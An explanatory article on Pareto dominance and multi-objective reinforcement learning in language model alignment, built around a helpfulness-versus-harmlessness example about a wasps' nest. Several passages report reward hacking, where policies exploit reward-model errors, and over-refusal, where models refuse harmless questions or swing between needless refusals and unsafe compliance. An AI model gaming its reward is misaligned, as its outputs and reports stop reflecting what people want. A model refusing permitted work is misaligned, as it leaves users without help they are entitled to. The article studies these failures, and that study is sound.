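# Pareto dominance and multi-objective reinforcement learning in language model alignment

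## Fine-tuning a language model on more than one reward

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a system learns from several reward signals at once. In language model alignment, which aims to make models behave as people want, these signals usually stand for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity. Each response then has several scores, and one response may be more helpful while another is safer. One response Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every quality and higher on at least one. For many pairs, neither response dominates, so whoever trains the model has to adopt some further rule, openly or by default.

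### Policies and rewards

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. So for any prompt $x$, the model defines a probability distribution over responses $y$. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$. Fine-tuning usually starts from a model already trained to imitate good human-written answers. This starting model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

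Training a model to imitate ideal answers has limits, because those answers are hard to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. In one example from the survey, an annotator compares two models' answers to the question of who the South African president is, and prefers the one that names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking the latest sources to the answer "Jacob Zuma".

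A reward model is trained on many such choices to give any response a score $r(x,y)$. It is typically a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number. Training assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each response is preferred half the time, and if they differ by 2, the higher-scored response is preferred about 88% of the time. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, since adding 100 to every score would fit the annotators' choices equally well. This makes no difference with a single reward, but with two it means that a response scoring 4 on both helpfulness and harmlessness is not necessarily as harmless as it is helpful.

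For some tasks, a short program can score responses instead, and researchers call such rewards verifiable. *See Every Block Once* (2026) uses one for Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The program awards 1.0 if the response contains an arithmetic expression that uses every number exactly once and equals the target, 0.1 if it contains an expression that fails either condition, and 0 if it contains no expression.

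*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes the field as having moved from learned rewards to verifiable ones. That description fits mathematics and coding better than general assistants, because no program can check whether a reply is tactful. Liu, Shi and Sun regard the two kinds of reward as complementary. Both are proxy rewards, meaning they only approximate what people want. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes this point about verifiable rewards. A mathematics checker typically ignores the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, and a coding reward depends on unit tests, which try a program on a limited set of inputs.

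### How training uses the scores

Most methods run the same loop. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model or the program scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Then the loop starts again with the new policy. Four methods come up throughout the literature:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) runs this loop with a limit on how far one update can move the policy. A second network estimates how much reward to expect, which makes the updates less noisy.
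- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops that second network. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and reinforces the responses that come out positive. The network it drops is typically as large as the policy, so the saving is roughly half of training memory and compute.
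- DPO (direct preference optimization) skips both the reward model and the loop. It adjusts the policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses.
- Best-of-n involves no training at all: the system draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward.

If nothing limits it, the training loop pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses that the reward model overrates. Liu, Shi and Sun list the usual symptoms as repetitive, overly verbose or stylistically exaggerated text that the reward model rates well but people do not. The problem gets worse as training continues, because the policy starts to produce responses unlike any that the annotators compared, and a reward model that was accurate on the old responses may not be accurate on the new ones.

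The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is calculated over responses drawn from the fine-tuned policy. It is the average logarithm of how many times as likely each response is under that policy as under the reference policy. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. If the fine-tuned policy always gives the same response, and the reference policy gave that response one time in a hundred, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. If the reference policy could never have given that response, the divergence is infinite.

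Training then maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, where $\beta$ is the amount of reward needed to offset one unit of divergence. Even training on one reward therefore involves a trade-off between reward and divergence from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for the policy in the example is 0.46, so the change improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty as applying when the policy makes likely what was unlikely under the reference policy, and warns that without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

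*λ-GRPO* (2025) treats the penalty for drifting from the reference policy as optional when the reward is verifiable. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty may restrict the policy for no benefit when a program can check the answers and count the length, since there is then no learned reward model to exploit. Dropping the penalty also frees the memory used by the reference policy. The argument looks sound where the check is close to the real goal, as with a single numerical answer. It is weaker for code, which can pass an incomplete set of tests and still be wrong.

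### From one reward to a reward vector

Developers usually want several things from a model. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) gives the example of a customer service chatbot that has to be helpful, harmless, honest, concise and consistent with the company's tone. A fuller explanation is less concise, and a more cautious model refuses some legitimate questions. Safe RLHF, one of the methods in the taxonomy, therefore keeps two separate scores, a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm.

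Programmed rewards multiply just as easily. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, work with three such tasks:

| Task | What the rewards measure |
|---|---|
| Calling external software tools | Correct calls; correct format |
| Mathematics | Correct answer; length within a limit |
| Writing code | Tests passed; length within a limit; few bugs |

*CorrGRPO* (2026) combines seven rewards for a single program, including rewards for valid syntax, compiling, running without an error, passing every test, and structural similarity to a reference solution.

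Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, write the general form as

$$r(x,y) = [r_1(x,y), \ldots, r_d(x,y)],$$

with one entry for each of $d$ objectives. This is the reward vector of the response. The entries can be quite fine-grained: in code generation there can be one for each test case. A program that passes only the first two of four tests and a program that passes only the last two have the same pass rate, but their reward vectors are different, and the difference may reflect two different approaches to the problem.

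Objectives can support one another or conflict. In *CorrGRPO*, a program must compile before it can run and run before it can pass its tests, so progress on the earlier execution rewards makes the later ones achievable. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues designed a maze with gold and diamonds to collect, lava to avoid and an exit to reach, laid out so that no single route can satisfy every objective. Most real tasks presumably fall between these two cases. Paunova advises developers to check how strongly their objectives correlate before choosing a method, because closely correlated ones may not need separate treatment.

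The common practice is to add the rewards and treat the sum as a single reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues describe this as the usual way of applying GRPO to several rewards, and *See Every Block Once* does the same for mathematics problems, giving the correct answer and the correct format equal weight. Even without explicit weights, adding rewards sets priorities among them, because the range chosen for each reward determines how much it can change the sum. In the tool-calling task, the format reward is either 0 or 1 and the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3, so correctness can change the sum by six points and format by only one.

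Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest in the attic, and two reward models each score four possible responses from 0 to 10. Higher is better on both scales, so a high harmlessness score means a safe response.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

Response A gives complete instructions that could badly hurt someone. Response C is a refusal. Responses B and D each give partial advice that carries some risk. The table shows the full output of the two reward models, which does not include a ranking of the responses.

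### Responses, policies and longer tasks

A policy can have a vector too. With a single reward, *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) defines the value of a policy on a prompt as the expected reward of its responses:

$$V^{\pi}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]$$

Taking the same average for each of the $d$ rewards gives $d$ numbers, which form the policy's expected reward vector. Averaging over prompts as well gives one vector for the whole model.

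The two kinds of vector can have the same values but mean different things. If a policy answers the question about wasps with A half the time and with C half the time, its expected reward vector is (5, 5), yet none of its responses scores (5, 5). Half the people who ask get dangerous instructions and the other half get a refusal. Another policy that always gives some fifth response scoring 5 on both scales would have the same expected reward vector, although anyone who used both models would notice the difference.

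It therefore matters whether a method or a result compares single responses or policies. Best-of-n chooses between single responses. GRPO involves both, since it compares the responses within a group to raise the policy's average reward. A benchmark table normally reports averages, so it describes policies. One model can have the higher average on every objective even though many of its responses score lower on all of them than the other model's responses to the same prompts.

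So far each task has been a single decision. A response is a sequence of tokens, but it receives a score only when it is complete, and researchers commonly treat the whole response as one action and each prompt as independent of the others. An agent takes many actions within a task, and each one changes the situation for the next. A model that repairs software, for example, may read files, edit them, run the tests and try again over dozens of steps. Each step can also have its own benefits and drawbacks, such as a test that now passes or computing time used.

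The standard description of such a task is a multi-objective Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. As Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the multi-objective version replaces that reward with a vector $\mathbf{R}_t$ of $d$ numbers at each step $t$. The vectors add up over the task to a return,

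$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \mathbf{R}_t,$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that can make later rewards count for less. The return of one run through the task corresponds to the reward vector of one response, and the average return over many runs corresponds to the expected reward vector. The step from one decision to many does not remove the difficulty in the table of four responses. Because returns are vectors, Vamplew and colleagues observe, the reward function alone does not put all policies in order from worst to best.

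## How Pareto dominance compares two reward vectors

Ranking some of the four answers about the wasps' nest doesn't require deciding how much helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth. Response B scores 4 on both scales and response D scores 3 on both, so anyone who wants more of both qualities should prefer B, however they weigh them. Pareto dominance extends this reasoning to any pair of reward vectors. It doesn't rank the full instructions (A) against the refusal (C), because each scores higher on one scale.

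### Definitions

Let $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ be reward vectors with $m$ entries, one per objective ($m$ is the same number as $d$ in the previous section). The table lists three forms of dominance from weakest to strongest, and each form implies the ones above it.

| Relation | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{a}$ weakly dominates $\mathbf{b}$ | $a_i \ge b_i$ for every $i$ | (4, 4) and (4, 4) |
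| $\mathbf{a}$ dominates $\mathbf{b}$, written $\mathbf{a} \succ \mathbf{b}$ | $a_i \ge b_i$ for every $i$, and $a_i > b_i$ for at least one | (4, 4) and (4, 3) |
| $\mathbf{a}$ strictly dominates $\mathbf{b}$ | $a_i > b_i$ for every $i$ | (4, 4) and (3, 3) |

The same definitions apply to policies, with expected reward vectors in place of the reward vectors of single responses.

Authors use these names differently, so each paper's definition is worth checking. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, call the middle relation simply "dominance" and add that it is also known as strict dominance. An engineering paper, *A Practical Guide to Optimizing Industrial Thermal Spraying through Comparative Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025), calls it weak dominance. *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023) uses "strict"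 for the middle relation and "strong" for the bottom one. In language model alignment, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, call a response Pareto-optimal if it beats two given responses on every objective. Elsewhere the term means that no achievable alternative dominates the response, which is a much stronger claim.

Comparing two vectors has four possible outcomes, one more than comparing two numbers. Either $\mathbf{a}$ dominates $\mathbf{b}$, $\mathbf{b}$ dominates $\mathbf{a}$, the two are equal, or they are incomparable, meaning each is higher than the other on at least one objective. Of the six pairs formed by the four wasp responses, dominance ranks only B over D. A is more helpful than B (10 against 4) but less harmless (0 against 4), while C is less helpful than B but more harmless. A is also more helpful than C but less harmless. D is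 incomparable with both A and C, even though B dominates it.

Three properties of dominance follow directly from the definition:

- It is irreflexive: no vector dominates itself, since no vector is higher than itself on any objective.
- It is transitive. If $\mathbf{a} \succ \mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{b} \succ \mathbf{c}$, then $a_i \ge b_i \ge c_i$ on every objective, and on the objective where $a_i > b_i$ it follows that $a_i > c_i$. Dominance therefore never runs in a circle.
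- It is not complete, as A and C show.

Incomparable responses should not be treated as tied, because ties are transitive and incomparability is not. B is incomparable with A, and A is incomparable with D, yet B dominates D. If a developer gave incomparable responses equal scores, B and D would both have the same score as A, which contradicts B's dominance over D.

### The Pareto front

The Pareto front is the set of achievable vectors that no achievable vector dominates. Among the four wasp responses, it consists of the vectors of A, B and C. The front depends on which vectors count as achievable, so if the model had never written B, D's vector would also be on it.

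The argument for discarding everything off the front depends on utility functions, which turn a reward vector into one number. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, consider utility functions that rise whenever one objective improves and no other gets worse. Every such function gives a dominating vector higher utility than the vector it dominates, so a dominated policy cannot be the best choice for anyone whose preferences have this form. They call the condition "quite a minimal constraint", and it is hard to dispute when the rewards measure what people want. It fails if more of a reward eventually becomes unwelcome, as with brevity, since few people want a one-word answer.

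The converse is also true. If $\mathbf{a}$ does not weakly dominate $\mathbf{b}$, then $\mathbf{b}$ is higher on some objective, and a weighted sum with nearly all its weight on that objective is higher for $\mathbf{b}$. So $\mathbf{a}$ weakly dominates $\mathbf{b}$ exactly when every weighted sum with non-negative weights is at least as high for $\mathbf{a}$ as for $\mathbf{b}$.

A vector is weakly Pareto-optimal if no achievable vector strictly dominates it. Suppose a fifth response, E, refuses to give instructions but explains how to find a pest controller, and scores 3 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness. E dominates the bare refusal C, which scores 0 and 10, so C is no longer on the Pareto front. But C is still weakly Pareto-optimal, because it has the maximum harmlessness score, so no response can score higher than C on both scales.

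Responses like C are a problem for search methods that rely on dominance. Zheng, Deng and Wang (2025), in *Weak Pareto Boundary*, study solutions that do well on some objectives and very badly on others. They define a solution's resistance to elimination as the reciprocal of the probability that a randomly sampled vector dominates it. If vectors were spread evenly over the square from 0 to 10, a quarter of them would dominate a middling response at (5, 5), giving it a resistance of 4. Only one in a hundred would dominate a useless but very safe response at (0, 9.9), giving it a resistance of 100. The evolutionary algorithms they tested keep many solutions of this kind and miss better ones, and none handled every version of the problem.

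Several policies can have the same expected reward vector, and a developer may not need them all. Roijers and colleagues define the front as a set of policies, and a Pareto coverage set as a subset of the front that contains, for every possible policy, one that dominates it or has an equal vector. A coverage set can therefore leave out all but one of the policies that share a vector. This is harmless only if the objectives capture everything that matters. For example, the policy that alternates between A and C would count as a duplicate of one that always scores (5, 5).

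### What dominance does not need

Pareto dominance compares two reward vectors one objective at a time, according to which score is larger, so it requires neither weights nor common units. Any strictly increasing rescaling of an objective leaves the result unchanged, such as adding 100 to every score, doubling every score or replacing each score with its rank from lowest to highest. This suits learned reward models because their zero points are arbitrary.

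Applying a strictly increasing function to every score preserves the dominance relations but can change how a weighted sum ranks the responses. With equal weights, the wasp responses score 10 (A), 8 (B), 10 (C) and 6 (D). If the developer first takes the square root of every score, the sums become 3.2 (A), 4 (B), 3.2 (C) and 3.5 (D), so B and D now rank above A and C.

Clipping can break this robustness because it is not strictly increasing. If the developer caps both scales at 3, B and D become equal. For policies, it also matters whether the rewards are transformed before or after averaging. The even mixture of A and C averages (5, 5), which dominates a policy that always gives B. If the developer takes square roots before averaging, the mixture averages about (1.6, 1.6) and always giving B yields (2, 2), so the dominance reverses.

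A developer who knows something about the relative importance of the objectives can use a stronger order, built from a convex cone, which is a set of vectors closed under addition and under multiplication by non-negative numbers. For a cone $C$, $\mathbf{a}$ is at least as good as $\mathbf{b}$ if $\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}$ lies in $C$, so the cone contains the changes that count as improvements. Ordinary weak dominance uses the cone of vectors with no negative entries, as *Vector Optimization with Gaussian Process Bandits* (2024) notes. Conversely, *FERERO* (2024) shows that for any partial order on a linear space, the vectors ranked at or above zero form a convex cone. Ararat and Tekin (2021), in *Vector Optimization with Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, describe the same orders through weights, where one vector beats another if it has the higher weighted sum for every weight in a permitted range.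 A narrower range corresponds to a larger cone, more dominance and a smaller front.

They illustrate this with four radiotherapy plans, scored on effect against the tumour and on damage to healthy tissue. All four are on the ordinary Pareto front, including one that does nothing and one that destroys the surrounding tissue. Requiring each objective to carry at least about 29% of the weight removes those two and keeps the two compromises. In the wasp example, requiring each objective to carry at least 40% of the weight removes the compromise, B, because its weighted sum is always 4 while those of A and C are between 4 and 6. A cone encodes a judgement about how much each objective matters, and it can eliminate compromises as well as extremes.

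### How often dominance ranks a pair

The price of avoiding weights is that many pairs remain unranked, and the price rises quickly with the number of objectives. Allmendinger and colleagues give a short calculation. Suppose the $m$ objectives are independent and continuous, so that exact ties have probability zero. On each objective, $\mathbf{a}$ is higher than $\mathbf{b}$ with probability 1/2. The probability that it is higher on all of them is $2^{-m}$, and the same holds for $\mathbf{b}$. So the probability that one dominates the other is

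$$2 \cdot 2^{-m} = 2^{1-m}.$$

If the objectives are independent, the chance that dominance ranks a random pair of reward vectors is 1/2 for two objectives, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten. Real decisions can have more objectives. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of military purchasing with about seventeen objectives for a single tank. With seventeen independent objectives, dominance would rank one random pair in 65,536.

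In a larger group, a vector has more rivals that might dominate it. Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, give a recursion for the probability $p_{m,n}$ that a given vector among $n$ random ones is non-dominated:

$$p_{m,n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} p_{m-1,u}, \qquad p_{1,n} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

To see why, rank the $n$ vectors on the last objective. Only the $u-1$ vectors above it can dominate the one in place $u$, and they do so only if they also beat it on the remaining $m-1$ objectives. Every place is equally likely, which explains the average. Multiplying $p_{m,n}$ by $n$ gives the expected number of non-dominated vectors:

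| Objectives | Chance that dominance ranks a random pair | Non-dominated out of 8 | Non-dominated out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.5 | 29 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 6.7 | 157 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 7.9 | 765 |

With eight responses and ten objectives, dominance rarely eliminates any response, and drawing more responses helps only slowly. For a fixed number of objectives $m$ and a large number of responses $n$, the non-dominated share is close to $(\ln n)^{m-1} / (n\,(m-1)!)$, which falls towards zero as $n$ grows. But Jacobovic and Zuk prove that if $m$ grows along with $n$, almost every vector is dominated when $m$ stays well below $\ln n$, and almost none is when $m$ stays well above it. Since $\ln 1000$ is only about 6.9, a developer who wants dominance to eliminate most of a sample needs either few objectives or a very large sample.

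Allmendinger and colleagues found that the non-dominated share also grew with the number of objectives in artificial optimisation problems. In random groups of ten solutions, about 30% were non-dominated with two objectives and 50% with three, close to the recursion's 29% and 51%. Among all solutions to each problem, the non-dominated share was under 5% with two objectives, about half with seven and over 99% with twenty.

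Dominance is more common with pass-or-fail rewards than with continuous ones, because pass-or-fail rewards allow ties. Suppose each of $m$ independent checks succeeds half the time. Then $\mathbf{a}$ is at least as high as $\mathbf{b}$ on a given check with probability 3/4, and the chance that one vector dominates the other is $2[(3/4)^m - (1/2)^m]$. With ten checks that is 11%, compared with 0.2% for ten continuous objectives.

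### Correlated objectives

Assuming that objectives are independent is convenient but often inaccurate. Dominance is more common when objectives are positively correlated and rarer when they are negatively correlated. In an extreme case of positive correlation, programs are scored only on whether they compile, run and pass their tests. A program must compile to run and must run to pass its tests, so any two programs either have equal scores or one dominates the other.

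In some measurements on alignment data, two objectives disagree more often than independent objectives would, and in others less often. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, counted how often two objectives favour different responses in HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people scored on five qualities. Li and colleagues made similar counts for HelpSteer and for BeaverTails, a set of safety-related questions. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) instead used reward models to score responses from a model not yet optimised for either objective.

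| Source | Objectives | Incomparable pairs | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoi and Dönmez | Helpfulness, correctness | 3% | 50% |
| Tsoi and Dönmez | Helpfulness, verbosity | 23% | 50% |
| Li and colleagues | Three HelpSteer objectives | 12% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues | All five HelpSteer objectives | 18% | 94% |
| Li and colleagues | Helpfulness, harmlessness (BeaverTails) | 54% | 50% |
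| *Which Preferences to Train On?* | Helpfulness, harmlessness (BeaverTails) | 74% | 50% |

The exact percentages depend on how researchers choose the pairs. Five objectives should produce at least as many conflicts as two of them alone, so the 18% and the 23% must come from different sets of pairs. Tsoi and Dönmez, for example, drop tied pairs. Still, the contrast is too large to be an artefact of how pairs are chosen. Dominance ranks most HelpSteer pairs even with five objectives, but only a minority of pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness, the main trade-off in safety training.

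Some of the conflict may come from the reward models. On another dialogue dataset, HH-RLHF, *Which Preferences to Train On?* found that one harmlessness reward model rewarded refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, while a second penalised the same refusals. A good answer is incomparable with a pointless refusal under the first model but could dominate it under the second.

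### Adding an objective

A dominated response can return to the front when the developer adds an objective, even though the responses themselves haven't changed. Suppose the developer adds brevity, and B scores 5 for it while D scores 9. B is now (4, 4, 5) and D is (3, 3, 9), so neither dominates the other.

Adding an objective rarely removes a response from the front. *Dynamic Multi-Objectives Optimization with a Changing Number of Objectives* (2016) argues that the old front always stays inside the new one, which is true if there are no ties. A response on the old front drops out only if another response matches it exactly on all the old objectives and beats it on the new one. For example, if two responses on the front both score (4, 4), adding brevity as an objective removes the one that scores lower on brevity. Apart from such cases, the front can only grow or stay the same, and a response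 that beats every other response on at least one objective is always on it. Dominance avoids weights, but it is sensitive to the choice of objectives, which is also a value judgement. However, including the same objective twice has no effect on dominance, whereas a second copy of the helpfulness reward would double the weight of helpfulness in a plain sum.

### Signs and small differences

Much of the optimisation literature minimises costs, while reinforcement learning maximises rewards. Developers convert between the two by reversing the sign of every score. Notation also varies between papers: Zheng and colleagues write $\mathbf{u} \prec \mathbf{v}$ when $\mathbf{u}$ dominates $\mathbf{v}$, while Jacobovic and Zuk write it when $\mathbf{v}$ dominates $\mathbf{u}$. With two objectives, a sign error on one makes every comparable pair without ties incomparable, and every incomparable pair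 comparable. Tsoi and Dönmez reversed the sign of verbosity on purpose to reward concise answers, and the share of pairs on which this objective conflicted with helpfulness rose from 22.6% to 77.4%.

Dominance also ignores the size of a difference, so small errors in the scores can change the result. A response at (4, 4) dominates one at (4, 3.99) but is incomparable with one at (1, 4.01). In both cases the result depends on a difference of 0.01, and few reward models are that precise. The problem gets worse with more objectives. If a response is truly better on all ten objectives, and each measured comparison is right 90% of the time independently of the others, the measured vectors show dominance only about 35% of the time.

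To measure how much room there is for error, Ararat and Tekin calculate the smallest improvement that would free a strictly dominated vector from strict dominance. They also calculate the smallest improvement a vector would need to weakly dominate another that it does not yet weakly dominate. D needs one extra point on either scale to escape strict dominance by B, and B needs six extra points of helpfulness to dominate A. They prove that the number of noisy evaluations needed to identify the front to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case, so halving the tolerance quadruples that number.

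Researchers therefore often settle for an approximate front. In the version that Roijers and colleagues describe, a set of policies is good enough if, for every possible policy, the set contains one that scores no more than $\varepsilon$ lower on any objective. This gives a smaller set and ignores negligible differences, but unlike exact dominance, the comparison is not transitive and depends on the scale of each objective. With a tolerance of 0.5, a score of 4 is close enough to 4.5, and 4.5 is close enough to 5, but 4 is not close enough to 5. Since $\varepsilon$ is an amount of reward, the developer also has to decide how large a difference matters on each scale, and rescaling an objective can change the result.

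## Rules for choosing when neither vector dominates

A Pareto front, exact or approximate, usually contains several vectors, but a developer normally wants one response or one model, and "maximise the reward vector" does not determine which to choose. Best-of-n has to return a single response, and a developer who saves snapshots of a model during training has to decide which is better. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, needs a rule for which vector counts as highest. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives such an agent either a function that turns each vector into a number or another way of ordering the vectors, chosen to match what the user wants.

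GRPO needs a comparison rule even to determine the direction of an update, because it makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a group consists of the four answers about the wasps' nest, with helpfulness listed first: A (10, 0), B (4, 4), C (0, 10) and D (3, 3). The developer could add each answer's two scores or use only the lower one.

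| Response | Sum | Sum minus average | Lower score | Lower score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +1.5 | 0 | −1.75 |
| B | 8 | −0.5 | 4 | +2.25 |
| C | 10 | +1.5 | 0 | −1.75 |
| D | 6 | −2.5 | 3 | +1.25 |

The two rules give every response opposite signs. Adding the scores trains the model towards dangerous instructions and bare refusals, and using the lower score trains it towards partial advice.

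If the developer does not state a rule, the software may supply one. Python compares two lists by their first unequal entries, so its `max` function returns A if helpfulness is listed first and C if harmlessness is. By default, `argmax` in the numerical library NumPy finds the largest number in the whole table. Here A's helpfulness and C's harmlessness tie, so it returns whichever comes first. PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, reports an error if asked to minimise a vector of losses. The usual fix is to sum or average the entries, which gives every objective the same weight.

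### Dominance alone

Dominance alone leaves A, B and C as candidates, and picking one at random would give the user dangerous instructions a third of the time.

In practice, people often use dominance to make a shortlist, then choose from it by another criterion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, says that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Its headline claim is that Beam has the highest refusal rate on harmful requests among open-weight models on the Pareto front. Someone more worried about needless refusals could prefer another model on the same front.

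### Weighted sum

The commonest rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

$$u(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i v_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0.$$

In a weighted sum, a point of harmlessness is worth the same amount of helpfulness whether the response is already very safe or very dangerous. With equal weights, A and C tie for first place.

Suppose option A scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, C scores the reverse, and B scores 4 on both. No weighted sum of the two scores selects B. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness has weight $1-w$, A totals $10w$ and C totals $10(1-w)$, so at least one of them totals 5 or more, while B always totals 4. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues give a larger example, in which a submarine trades the value of the treasure it collects against the time it takes. Ten deterministic policies are Pareto-optimal, but only four of them are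 best under some choice of weights. This limit of weighted sums applies to fixed options and weakens when a policy can choose between them at random.

The scores also need comparable scales. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a language model to predict how software environments respond to an agent, combines two rewards. A second language model grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, for a total of 5 to 25. For some predictions, a program also returns 0 or 1, which the developers rescale to 0 or 25 before combining the two rewards at a ratio of 9 to 1. If that ratio means weights of 0.9 for the grader and 0.1 for the program, passing the program's check adds 2.5 to the reward, slightly less than three extra points from the grader would add. Without the rescaling, passing would add only 0.1, and the check could have almost no effect on training.

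### Worst objective

The max-min rule judges a vector by its lowest entry:

$$u(\mathbf{v}) = \min_i v_i.$$

Ranked by lowest score, B comes first with 4, followed by D with 3, while A and C both get 0. Using this rule means assuming that no amount of one quality makes up for a shortage of another. It suits objectives that are all indispensable, but only the lowest score counts, so a response at (4, 10) ties with B even though it dominates B.

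Leximin compares the vectors' lowest scores, then their second-lowest if those are equal, and so on. It ranks (4, 10) above (4, 4), and its winner is always Pareto-optimal. It still treats the objectives as interchangeable, so A and C, which have the same scores in a different order, remain tied.

Both versions depend on where each scale starts, which is awkward for learned reward models with arbitrary zero points. If the developer adds 5 to every harmlessness score, a weighted sum still ranks the responses in the same order. But the lowest scores of A, B, C and D become 5, 4, 0 and 3, so max-min now picks A, the dangerous instructions.

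### Distance from an ideal point

A related rule starts from an ideal point $\mathbf{z}$, which usually combines the best score available on each objective even though no single response achieves them all. It then minimises the largest weighted shortfall, known as the Chebyshev distance:

$$u(\mathbf{v}) = -\max_i\, w_i\,|z_i - v_i|.$$

For the wasp responses, the ideal point is (10, 10). With both weights equal to 1, the distances are 10 for A, 6 for B, 10 for C and 7 for D, so the rule selects B. Changing the weights can select any of the three responses on the front, including B, which a weighted sum can never select. The rule selects A if helpfulness has more than 62.5% of the total weight, C if harmlessness does, and B in between.

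The difficulty is choosing the ideal point. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues note that researchers typically use the highest return seen so far on each objective, so the rule changes during training. If the model has produced only A and B, the ideal point is (10, 4), and A is closer to it (distance 4) than B is (distance 6). Once the model produces the refusal C, which nobody would choose, the ideal point moves to (10, 10) and B becomes closer, reversing the developer's preference between A and B.

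### Lexicographic order

A lexicographic rule ranks the objectives by importance, compares two vectors on the most important one, and moves to the next only if they tie. The rule picks C if harmlessness ranks first and A if helpfulness does. The scores don't need common units because the rule never compares scores across objectives.

Lexicographic ordering compares the second objective only when the first is tied, so no gain in the second can make up for even a tiny loss in the first. If harmlessness comes first, a complete and careful answer with a harmlessness score of 9.99 loses to a bare refusal with a score of 10. Exact ties almost never happen with continuous scores, so the second objective has practically no influence on training.

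No real-valued function can represent a lexicographic order over continuous scores, a result associated with the economist Gérard Debreu. Suppose a function $u$ could, with harmlessness ranked first and both scores running from 0 to 10. At each harmlessness score $h$, a response with helpfulness 10 must have a higher $u$ than a response with helpfulness 0, so there is an interval between the two values. Because harmlessness has priority, the interval for a higher $h$ lies entirely above the interval for a lower one, so no two intervals overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, so each real number $h$ between 0 and 10 would need a different fraction. There are more real numbers in that range than there are fractions, so $u$ cannot exist.

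A weighted sum can reproduce the lexicographic order if scores come in steps. For whole-number scores from 0 to 10, $11 \times \text{harmlessness} + \text{helpfulness}$ gives exactly that order, because one step of harmlessness outweighs the largest possible difference in helpfulness. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) takes this approach to train a model that asks clarifying questions before it answers sensitive requests. Safety is either 0 or 1, and its weight is far larger than the penalty for refusing a harmless request. In early experiments with the two weights roughly equal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying unsafely. The paper gives no figures for those runs, but the result is consistent with the weights used, since nearly equal weights make avoiding a needless refusal worth about as much as avoiding an unsafe answer.

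### Floors

The last rule sets a minimum for some objectives and maximises another:

$$\max_{\mathbf{v}}\ v_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_j \ge c_j \ \text{ for } j = 2, \ldots, m.$$

The rule "harmlessness at least 3, then as helpful as possible" excludes A and picks B. A harmlessness floor of 0 would pick A, and a floor of 5 would pick C. Each floor is in the units of its own objective, so the objectives don't need a common scale. Safe RLHF, which has a separate cost for harm, is an example from language models. According to *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), developers fine-tune the policy under safety constraints, which requires specialised algorithms.

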